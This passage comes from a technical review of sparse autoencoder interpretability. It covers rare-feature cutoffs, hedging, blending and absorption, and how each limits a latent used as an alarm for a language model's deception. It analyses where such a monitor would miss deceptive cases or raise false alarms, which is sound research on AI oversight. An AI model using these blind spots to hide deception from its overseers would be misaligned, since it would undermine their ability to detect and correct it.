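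However, the exponent differed between dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that frequency fell with rank to the power 0.74 in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents, and to the power 0.57 in one with 32,000. The table shows the cutoff each exponent would imply if latents matched features one to one.

| Measurement | Exponent | Fall in the cutoff when the dictionary is 10 times wider |
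|---|---|---|
| Concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1 | About 10 times |
| Latent frequency, Gemma 2 2B TopK | 1.00 to 1.20 | 10 to 16 times |
| Squared activation, Gemma 2 2B TopK | 1.03 to 1.27 | 11 to 19 times |
| Latent frequency, Gemma Scope | 0.57 to 0.74 | 4 to 6 times |

The Sonnet figure deserves the most weight because it is based on concepts that may or may not have a latent, while the other figures cover only what the dictionaries had already learned.

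The least-used TopK latents were even rarer than the power law predicts. The model's features may really become rarer this quickly, or the SAE may have used its last few latents poorly. If the SAE used them poorly, the cutoff would be higher than the width rule suggests. A small test sample is probably not the explanation, because an average latent was active about 390 times in the 100,000 tokens tested.

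### Rare features can go missing even when there is room

Experiments on artificial data show that training can lose rare features even when the dictionary is wide enough to keep them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had a target L0 of 20 and exactly 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered nearly all of them. When frequencies varied, all four types of SAE recovered only the most common features, although TopK again did best. The setup has 32 features per dimension, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

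The overall error is a poor indicator of this. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a smaller artificial example with Zipf-like frequencies, in which an SAE could fit the rare features badly without visibly affecting the squared error.

In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents that match labelled features of birds. Very few of the photographs show purple underparts, and the best-matching latent for that feature retrieved four images, none of which had it. The paper attributes this to rarity, which is plausible, but a single failure isn't enough to rule out other causes.

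Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closest to a newer test of the cutoff. They prove that under certain conditions, including the right L0, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature whose frequency satisfies

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature is safe if it is common enough compared with all the features beyond the $m$th put together. Unlike the derivation of the width rule, the proof does not assume that features are at right angles or that each latent stands for one feature.

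The guarantee is very weak, though. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank to the power 1.2, the number of features covered for $m$ latents grows only as $m^{1/6}$. For 12 million latents, that is about 15, times a constant. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features than this in simulations, and the Sonnet dictionaries also recovered far more. The theorem supports the order in which dictionaries learn features but is little help in predicting how many they learn.

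To test the order, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to persist. This is consistent with wider dictionaries keeping the common features and adding rarer ones. They did not measure a cutoff frequency, and they left language models' internal activations for future work.

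### How much data a wide dictionary needs

Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) later measured a similar relationship in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of distinct activations in the training data, repeating them to keep total training constant. Reconstruction improved as they added distinct activations, then levelled off. In their longest runs, it levelled off at 20 to 40 million distinct activations for a dictionary with 16,000 latents. This number doubled with each doubling of width, reaching 160 to 320 million for 128,000 latents.

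That is about 1,200 to 2,400 different activations per latent. A feature at a cutoff of $1/m$ would also appear in the data that many times. If the trend continued to a billion latents, the SAE would need one to two trillion different activations. This estimate indicates the scale at best, because a billion latents is thousands of times the widths that Koriagin and colleagues tested, and each setting had only one training run.

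Repeating the same data cannot add a feature that the data lack. If samples were independent, the chance that a feature is missing from $U$ activations would be $(1-p)^U$. Koriagin and colleagues recommend stopping at the point where reconstruction levels off, which cuts storage eightfold for their widest dictionary, from 1.28 billion activations to 160 million. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, this would lower the chance that it appears at all from 72% to 15%, while the explained variance hardly changes. Storing less does no harm if the dictionary has no room for such a feature, but it would hurt a team that had reserved a latent for one.

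### Dead and nearly dead latents

The Sonnet study ties the cutoff to the number of working latents, but that number is uncertain for the largest dictionary. A latent active once in 11.7 million tokens has only about a 57% chance of activating during the ten-million-token test for dead latents, so a longer test would probably have shown that more latents work. In the smallest dictionary, a latent at the cutoff would nearly always have activated during the test.

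Many latents that aren't dead are also rarely active. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained TopK dictionaries with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the latents were active at least once, but 75% were active less than a tenth as often as the average latent. This may not be a flaw, since in an exploratory comparison of nine training setups, those with more of these latents tended to reconstruct the activations better. Removing rarely used latents to tidy up a dictionary could remove the rare features a team most wants to keep.

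### Whose data sets the frequency?

A feature's frequency in the SAE's training data determines how much the SAE gains by learning it. Its frequency in the language model's own training data could matter too, because the model may represent a rarely seen concept weakly or not at all. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two effects, since they trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's pre-training data.

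Peng and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's training data. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, and features that occurred often in both collections were more likely to match. The SAE's training data therefore seem to strongly influence which features it learns. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, however, because SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds also learn partly different features.

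If the SAE's training data matter this much, the rule that a once-in-a-billion concept needs a billion latents refers to the concept's frequency in those data. A feature for deceiving users might be far more common in conversations with users than on the web, in which case an SAE trained on conversations would need fewer latents to learn it.

### Scaling laws and curved features

Researchers often judge wider dictionaries by how far the reconstruction error falls. Gao and colleagues found that at one layer of GPT-4 the error followed a law that Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write as

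$$L(m,k) = A(k)\,m^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

with $m$ latents, of which $k$ are active. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and faster when more latents may be active. The second is a floor that extra width does not remove.

Reconstruction error can depend on the shape of the activations, so a falling error need not mean that a dictionary is learning rare features, and the error floor need not come from rare features it still lacks. Zaher and colleagues fitted the law to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across 68 layers and found that the shape of the activations helped predict how quickly extra width reduced the error. In artificial data where they could vary the shape directly, the number of dimensions governed how quickly the error fell, and curvature governed how much remained at the largest width. Part of the remaining error may therefore come from common features that curve, which straight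 directions reconstruct badly.

Curved features can also use up latents. Concepts such as years, colours and temperatures vary continuously, and a model may place their values along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the latents rebuilt it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. In the manifold for years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to every year that ended in the same digit.

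In principle, a dictionary could keep adding latents for a common feature instead of learning rarer ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* simulates a dictionary in which the most common feature is a manifold that always benefits from more latents. With 100 million latents, the dictionary learns only 3 million features. The error still falls smoothly as a power of width, much as it would if every new latent represented a new feature.

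The simulation looks alarming, but it says less about the cutoff frequency than about the number of features found. In the paper's model, when the manifold exponent $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Substituting this number for the rank $i$ in the frequency law $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ gives the cutoff:

$$p_{\text{cutoff}} \;\propto\; \left(m^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}\right)^{-(1+\alpha)} = m^{-(1+\beta)}.$$

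Even when manifolds take most of the latents, the cutoff falls slightly faster than $1/m$. The simulated dictionary finds few features because feature frequency falls steeply with rank. The rarest feature it finds is about five billion times rarer than the most common one. A cutoff near $1/m$, as in Sonnet, is therefore compatible with manifolds taking many latents or few.

It is not yet known whether real dictionaries behave like the simulation. The paper treats the Gemma Scope exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 as values of $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7, which would let manifolds take over. This looks like a mistake, because under the paper's definition those exponents equal $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and manifolds could not take over. The paper's experiments on artificial manifolds are also somewhat reassuring, because extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension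 when the strength of the feature varied, as it probably does in real models.

The paper also found that few Gemma Scope latents point in nearly the same direction as another latent, whereas many would if thousands of them covered one manifold. Bhalla and colleagues caution that latents covering different parts of a manifold need not have similar directions, so this check could miss milder cases. Dictionaries therefore seem likely to waste a moderate number of latents on common manifolds, but not thousands on a single one.

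### Limiting information with noise

A different way to restrict a dictionary is to add noise to its latents, so that each can carry less information. Baker and Li tested this with a variational SAE, which draws each latent's value from a Gaussian distribution instead of computing it exactly. If the mean $\mu$ varies from token to token and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a latent can carry at most about

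$$\tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. They expected the noise to wash out fine distinctions first and so push the dictionary towards more general features.

It did not do so in either version they tried. In the fixed-variance version, the usual setup in public code, the SAE never samples noise, so the extra loss term is just a penalty on squared activations. If anything, this penalty favours spreading one direction over several latents. Two latents that each carry half of an activation of size $c$ incur a penalty proportional to $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$, compared with $c^2$ for a single latent.

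When the SAE sampled noise, the noise disrupted the selection of latents. Even the smallest permitted noise was at least 80 times the typical gap between the last latent that TopK keeps and the first it drops. In one trained dictionary, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped by 11%, compared with 7% expected by chance. Explained variance fell from 90% to 33%.

Baker and Li did not count general and specific latents. They infer from how the noise acts that there is no shift towards general features, and they used only one small model and one dictionary size. Their result does not contradict the theory of Gaussian components, in which fine detail is lost first, because that theory does not involve selecting a fixed number of latents. But the result means a team cannot count on this kind of noise to remove detail while keeping a general deception latent intact.

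## When is a rare feature blended into a common one?

If a feature below the cutoff usually occurs with a more common one, the common feature's latent can pick up part of it, even though the width rule counts the rarer feature as missing. Whether this hedging helps the deception alarm depends on how large that part is.

### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with a single latent on artificial activations made of two features at right angles. The first feature (the parent) was active on a quarter of the samples. The second (the child) was active only when the parent was, on 20% of those samples. The trained latent blended the two features, with a child component about a quarter the size of its parent component.

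They then calculated the loss for every direction between the two features. When the parent was active alone in 30% of samples and both features were active in 10%, the loss was lowest at an intermediate direction, and an L1 penalty did not move the minimum. For these frequencies, the best direction is the parent plus 0.30 times the child, which lowers the squared error from 0.100 to 0.070. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so a dictionary with too few latents gets a lower loss by reconstructing both features imperfectly.

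The second feature is blended in with the same sign as its correlation with the first. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the latent gained a negative component of the second. When the second feature was more likely to occur with the first but could also occur alone, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging, because a latent with a positive component of the second feature would also fire when that feature occurred alone. The penalty does not prevent hedging when the second feature is a child of the first, since the child never occurs alone. With a second latent, the SAE separated the two features if they were merely correlated.

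Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. They compared the results with SAEs trained for just as long without the extra latents. If an old latent's direction contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the direction should lose that part. On Gemma 2 2B, this effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one dictionary, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took its largest component from an old latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

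The measure is an average over all the old latents, so it gives no figure for any particular rare feature. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated features, in which case a blended latent describes the model correctly.

### How much of a rare child is left

Suppose the parent always has strength 1, and a child of equal strength accompanies it in a fraction $q$ of its firings. The latent has the value 1 whenever the parent is present, and it writes the parent plus $b$ times the child. Per firing, the average squared error is

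$$E(b) = q(1-b)^2 + (1-q)\,b^2 = q - 2qb + b^2.$$

The error is smallest at $b = q$, so the best direction is parent + $q$ · child. Leaving the child out gives an error of $q$, and the best blend lowers it to $q - q^2$. The blend therefore recovers a fraction $q$ of the child's energy (its average squared size).

For the first experiment above, this gives a child component of 0.20, slightly below the 0.25 that Chanin and colleagues observed. If the latent's value can also rise when the child is present, the optimal component is about 0.24. This refinement makes almost no difference when $q$ is small.

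At $q = 0.01$, the latent recovers 1% of the child's energy. It fires on every occurrence of the parent, so an operator who used it as a deception alarm would get 99 false alarms for every real case. Setting a threshold on its activation would help little. If the encoder tilts toward the child as much as the decoder does, the child raises the activation by about 1%. If the parent's own strength has a standard deviation of 10%, a threshold that flags 1% of firings without the child would catch about 1.3% of firings with it.

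The cutoff frequency limits $q$, because a child without a latent is rarer than the cutoff and a parent with one is more common. If the child always occurs with the parent, $q$ is the child's frequency divided by the parent's. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, the cutoff was about once in 11.7 million tokens, so for a feature that occurs once in a billion, $q$ is at most about 0.012, even with the rarest parent that has a latent. This estimate assumes equal strengths and a single parent, and several latents together might carry more. Still, a single latent should hold a substantial share of a missing feature only if the feature is only slightly rarer than the cutoff.

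### When a joint latent wins

Mencattini and colleagues treat mixing as a third quantity to trade against the rate $R$, counted in active latents, and the distortion $D$. They define the polysemanticity of a dictionary as

$$P = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m \Big(1 - \max_i \cos^2(\hat w_j, w_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. A latent that points along one concept contributes 0, and one halfway between two concepts contributes 0.5. The parent latent with 1% of the child mixed in contributes only 0.0001, so a dictionary can score as almost perfectly pure while the child is practically lost. The measure also needs the true concept directions, which nobody has for a real model, and none of the common substitutes that they tested clearly behaved as the theory requires.

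The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function gives the lowest rate that meets a limit on each of the other two quantities:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min\{R : D \le D_0,\ P \le P_0\}.$$

Tightening the limit on polysemanticity leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so the lowest rate either rises or stays the same. This follows from the definition and does not show that purity always raises the rate. Purity can raise it because, by the identity $D + R = \mathbb{E}\|c\|_0$, an active latent for one concept removes exactly one unit of squared error, while a latent that writes two concepts removes two units when both are present. If a mixed dictionary reaches an error that no pure one can match with $k$ active latents, a pure dictionary needs more than $k$ to be as accurate.

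Their smallest example has three concepts and two latents, both of which may be active at once. Call the concepts $s$ (a rare safety concept), $c$ (a common one) and $o$ (some other concept). A pure dictionary with latents for $c$ and $o$ gets $s$ wrong whenever it occurs, so its error is $P(s)$. A mixed dictionary replaces the latent for $c$ with one that writes $s + c$ when both are present. It makes an error whenever exactly one of the two occurs. The mixed dictionary wins if

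$$P(s \text{ and } c) > P(c \text{ without } s), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(s \mid c) > \tfrac12.$$

Suppose $c$ occurs on 10% of tokens, and $s$ occurs on 1% of those tokens and nowhere else. The pure dictionary has an error of 0.001, and the mixed one has an error of 0.099, which is 99 times as large. The best choice is therefore to leave $s$ out, even though it never occurs without $c$.

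Two other dictionaries in the example cover the safety concept. One leaves out $o$ and has one latent for $s$ and $c$ together and another for $c$ without $s$. If $s$ never occurs without $c$, the paper's inequality for this case reduces to $P(s) > P(o)$, which is the width rule. The other dictionary merges the two common concepts, $c$ and $o$, to free a latent for the rare concept $s$. This is worthwhile only if $c$ and $o$ rarely occur without each other.

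### Why one model blends and the other omits

The parent-child calculation gave a faint blend and the three-concept example gave none, because the three-concept example assumes that a latent either writes a concept in full or leaves it out. In the formula for $E(b)$, this restricts $b$ to 0 or 1. The error is $q$ when $b=0$ and $1-q$ when $b=1$, so the best choice is whichever value of $b$ is closer to $q$.

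| Share of parent firings with the child ($q$) | Child energy recovered, any blend allowed | Child energy recovered, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0% (omitted) |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% (omitted) |
| 0.6 | 60% | 33% (blended) |
| 0.9 | 90% | 89% (blended) |

An SAE's decoder can use any weights, so the fractional model is closer to real dictionaries. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing assumption is a simplification to keep the problem tractable. Under either model, however, when the child is a rare safety feature, the parent's latent is useless for detecting it.

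### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation. Mencattini and colleagues argue that joint occurrence causes it, because their inequalities contain only the probabilities of concepts occurring together or apart. Two simple cases support them within their own model. If all three concepts are independent and each occurs on 60% of tokens, the pure dictionary has an error of 0.60 and the mixed one 0.48, so mixing reduces error even at zero correlation. If a parent occurs on 1% of tokens and a child accompanies it 49% of the time, their correlation is about 0.70, yet the joint latent gives a higher error because the child accompanies the parent less than half the time.

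The first case also depends on the paper's assumption that the SAE has no fixed offset. An offset that always added the omitted concept would cut the pure dictionary's error to 0.40, below that of the mixed one. Real SAEs usually have such an offset. When Chanin and colleagues made their two features independent, the offset included the second feature at a strength equal to that feature's frequency, and the latent stayed pure.

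With a free offset, the best child component in the parent-child calculation becomes

$$b = P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent}) - P(\text{child} \mid \text{no parent}).$$

This is zero for independent features and negative for features that occur together less often than by chance, as in the experiments. The fraction of the child's variance that the parent's latent recovers then equals their squared correlation. Correlation is therefore the better guide for SAEs with an offset, and joint occurrence is the better guide for SAEs without one. The dispute matters little when the child is rare, because the second probability is then close to zero.

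### Is blending a data problem?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the optimizer. In their model, the best dictionary of a given size depends only on how often each combination of concepts occurs. But a wider dictionary can avoid the mixing. In the same model, a pure dictionary with a latent for every concept and no limit on L0 reaches zero error. This doesn't contradict their conclusion, because the pure dictionary uses more active latents, but an alarm operator may be happy to accept that. They also end with a broader recommendation, calling for work on architectures, optimization and data together.

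Adding examples of deception can increase blending if they all contain the same common parent feature. The added examples raise $q$, so a dictionary too narrow to give deception its own latent will mix more of it into the parent's. Starting from $q = 0.01$, making those examples 99 times as common raises $q$ to one half. A wide dictionary would normally give deception its own latent well before then, because the features at its cutoff are much rarer than a common parent. The same extra data could therefore produce a usable deception detector in a wide dictionary but more blending in a narrow one.

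These calculations describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, with at least one latent available per feature. In most settings, some features formed parent-child pairs. No SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the paper's definition of a merge. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small batches, also produced no full recoveries or merges.

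This result is weak evidence against hedging. Each child appeared in one of every 32 occurrences of its parent, so the predicted blend would have a child component of about 0.03, below the 0.1 needed to count as a merge. These SAEs also had enough latents for every feature, so their width gave no reason to expect hedging. But the result shows that a trained SAE can learn a dictionary quite unlike the theoretical optimum. These SAEs used a plain L1 penalty, and other designs may behave differently.

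### Too few active latents also mix features

A feature can have its own latent and still get mixed with others if the limit on active latents (L0) is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were affected most. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so training favoured the mixed one.

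Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 started too low kept many mixed latents even after L0 reached the correct value.

The paper proves that under a TopK limit, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum if some input has more than $k$ active features. Suppose that on some tokens TopK keeps latent $i$ but drops feature $j$, which is also present. Shifting latent $i$ slightly towards $j$ then reconstructs part of the missing feature. For small shifts, the error on these tokens falls in proportion to how often they occur, while the error on other tokens grows only with the square of the shift.

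The proof assumes an SAE without offsets and requires only that the features sometimes occur together. In the paper's experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and anticorrelated features mixed negatively. The proof's formula always favours a positive mixture, so the negative mixtures probably depend on the offset, as in narrow dictionaries.

When a rare feature such as deception occurs alongside a common one, this kind of mixing can help the rare feature's latent much more than the common one's. Including some deception in a common latent's direction helps little, because deception is absent from nearly all of that latent's firings. Suppose the common feature is always present when the deception latent fires, but TopK drops the common feature's latent on a fifth of those tokens. If the two features have nearly equal strengths and all other latents stay unchanged, the same algebra gives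 the deception latent a best direction of deception plus about 0.12 times the common feature. The deception latent would then respond weakly to the common feature even without deception. Whether this produces false alarms depends on how often the weak response gets past TopK.

The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents mixed features least near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the dictionary was too narrow. An operator who lowers L0 to make a narrow dictionary easier to read may therefore add to the mixing that its width already causes.

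In language models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. They reasoned that latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate a correct L0 of about 200 to 250, and classifiers that read a few latents also worked best at about that level. Most public SAEs in their survey had an L0 below 100. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found that L0 affected their hedging measure much less than width did. But that measure only detects features that gain a new latent, and a low L0 also mixes features that already have one.

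The estimate of 200 to 250 is imprecise because the overlap curves are sometimes nearly flat over a wide range. They are better at ruling out a very low L0 than at identifying the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits them all. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also reports that L0 governs a trade-off between precision and recall in larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. So a team that chooses L0 by reconstruction error alone also sets, without measuring it, how many false alarms it accepts for each case of deception it catches.

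## Why can a larger dictionary leave gaps in a general feature?

Widening a dictionary reduces omission and hedging, because more features get latents of their own. It also changes the latents for features that the narrower dictionary already covered. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, a single San Francisco latent split into eleven in the largest dictionary. An operator with an alarm on the original latent would have to find all eleven to get the same coverage from the largest dictionary.

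If the general latent disappears, the operator at least knows to look for the latents that replaced it. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and looks intact despite its gaps.

### How much of a wider dictionary is new?

A latent used to split an existing feature could have been used for a missing one. To measure how many latents do each, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. When a latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary is added to the 768-latent one, the reconstruction error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the combined dictionary adds it to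 the reconstruction twice, and the error usually rises.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They count a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one is at most 0.7. They also report the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents separately.

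| Closest match in the 768-latent dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35.

The threshold is rough. Leask and colleagues chose it after looking at the data, and used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Even when they compared dictionaries of equal width, about 6% of the latents counted as novel.

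Bussmann and Leask put the novel share at about 35%, and Bussmann and colleagues later wrote that only a third of the latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. That third is of all the latents in the larger dictionary, not just the added ones. If a dictionary grows from $m$ to $2m$ latents, about $0.7m$ are novel and $1.3m$ cover what $m$ latents covered before. So roughly 70% of the added capacity goes to new information and 30% to describing old information in more detail. For the pair in the table, the novel share was 43%.

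The finer latents mainly reduce L0, the number of latents active on an input. When Leask and colleagues replaced old latents with their counterparts in the larger dictionary, L0 almost always fell. A dictionary can also reduce L0 by combining unrelated features. For example, six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one.

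### Why the general latent falls silent

Suppose a child feature never occurs without its parent, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Suppose also that their directions, $p$ for the parent and $c$ for the child, are perpendicular unit vectors, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. A token with only the parent has the activation $p$, and a token with both has $p + c$.

If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both latents have an activation of 1 on a child token, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. If the child's latent instead points along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct $p + c$ perfectly with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, as long as the parent latent is inactive. The parent latent works as before on tokens with the parent alone. Both dictionaries have zero error on all these tokens, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours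 it.

An ordinary SAE encoder can produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, the latent scores 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. Its decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so someone who inspects only the decoder direction would miss the gap.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the dictionary can get there gradually. If the child's latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's contribution, the penalty on a child token is

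$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Their own version falls from 2 to 1 because they leave the combined direction at its full length of $\sqrt2$, whereas SAE training usually fixes the length at 1. Either way, every step towards absorption lowers the loss. In this idealized case the child can be arbitrarily rare, because nothing on the other side of the balance gets worse.

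However, absorption requires the child feature to have its own latent. If the dictionary is too narrow to include one, the same hierarchy leads to hedging instead, as Chanin and colleagues show in their paper on hedging.

TopK has no L1 penalty but creates the same incentive for absorption, because an inactive parent latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in artificial data using a version of TopK that sets the limit across a batch of tokens.

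Absorption also shortens the description in bits if each active latent has to be named separately. In the GPT-2 example, where naming an active latent takes about 22 bits, silencing the parent latent saves those 22 bits on every child token. With a code that used the hierarchy, silencing the parent would save nothing, because naming the child already implies the parent. Absorption therefore results from using bits to encode redundant information, not from a lack of room for the parent.

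In real models, a child feature may sometimes occur without its parent, and feature strengths vary. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in a small artificial example, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1.00 on a typical child token, and turned off completely when the parent was somewhat weaker. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation on tokens with both features fell only to 0.67. An alarm with a high threshold could miss these weaker activations.

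### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a word's first letter, a general feature whose correct value they could check on any word. They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on that word. They trained a linear probe on these activations and used it as the reference. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched the probe for each letter.

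No dictionary's latents matched the probe's accuracy. In one dictionary at layer 3, the latent for words that start with S had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) This was the latent that missed "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

The "short" latent, which fired instead, had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually was on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Turning it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, turning it off had no significant effect.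 The model was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had stored in the "short" latent.

The stitching test would probably classify a latent like this as novel, because most of its direction is unrelated to the letter S. The combined latent in the derivation above has a similarity of 0.707 to the parent, almost exactly at the threshold. So a latent that adds new information can also take over cases from an old one, and the number of novel latents does not measure how many gaps they cause.

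Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their count is conservative because it includes a word only if none of the main latents for the letter activates and a single other latent clearly takes their place. Bussmann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and measured an absorption rate of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for a nested dictionary of the same size.

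Absorption also affects features based on meaning rather than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, its counterpart often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives a fuller account of this example. With 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original fired only on variants of "she". The latents for individual names probably still included the female direction, but it no longer had its own activation.

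### What a general deception latent could miss

Suppose that ten kinds of deception are equally common, and that four of them have their own latents, which have fully absorbed the general deception latent. The general latent would then detect only 60% of cases, even if it never gave a false alarm. The experiments concern spelling and names, so it is a hypothesis that deception behaves like this. However, Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would matter.

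The hypothesis also depends on how the model represents deception. Absorption needs a specific feature that nearly always occurs with the general one. If the model uses one feature for both sincere and insincere flattery, that feature often occurs without deception, so the incentive for absorption is weaker or absent.

Researchers usually check a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. That would not reveal the gap, because in this case all of those texts would contain deception. The latent is inactive on the missing cases, so to find them an auditor needs labelled examples of each kind of deception and has to measure how often the latent fires on each kind.

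The cutoff frequency suggests that the gaps would be among the more common kinds of deception. If a kind is too rare to have its own latent, there is no specific latent to absorb the general feature, so the general latent should still fire on it. In the derivation, a child direction at right angles to $p$ does not affect a parent latent that reads only along $p$. Widening the dictionary gives rarer kinds their own latents too, and each new latent could make the general one miss more cases. Adding many examples of one kind of deception to the SAE's training data could have the same effect.

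### Does enough width solve the problem?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, if the hierarchy is strict, an idealized dictionary with an L1 penalty cannot contain both a general feature and all its specific kinds at an optimum, however wide it is.

The argument asks whether any small change to the latents' activations would lower the loss. If one would, the dictionary is not at an optimum. For two latents, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, and let $\bar z_2$ be the average activation of the second. If the second is off on at least some tokens, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

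$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \left[\;\min_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2},\;\; \max_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}\;\right],$$

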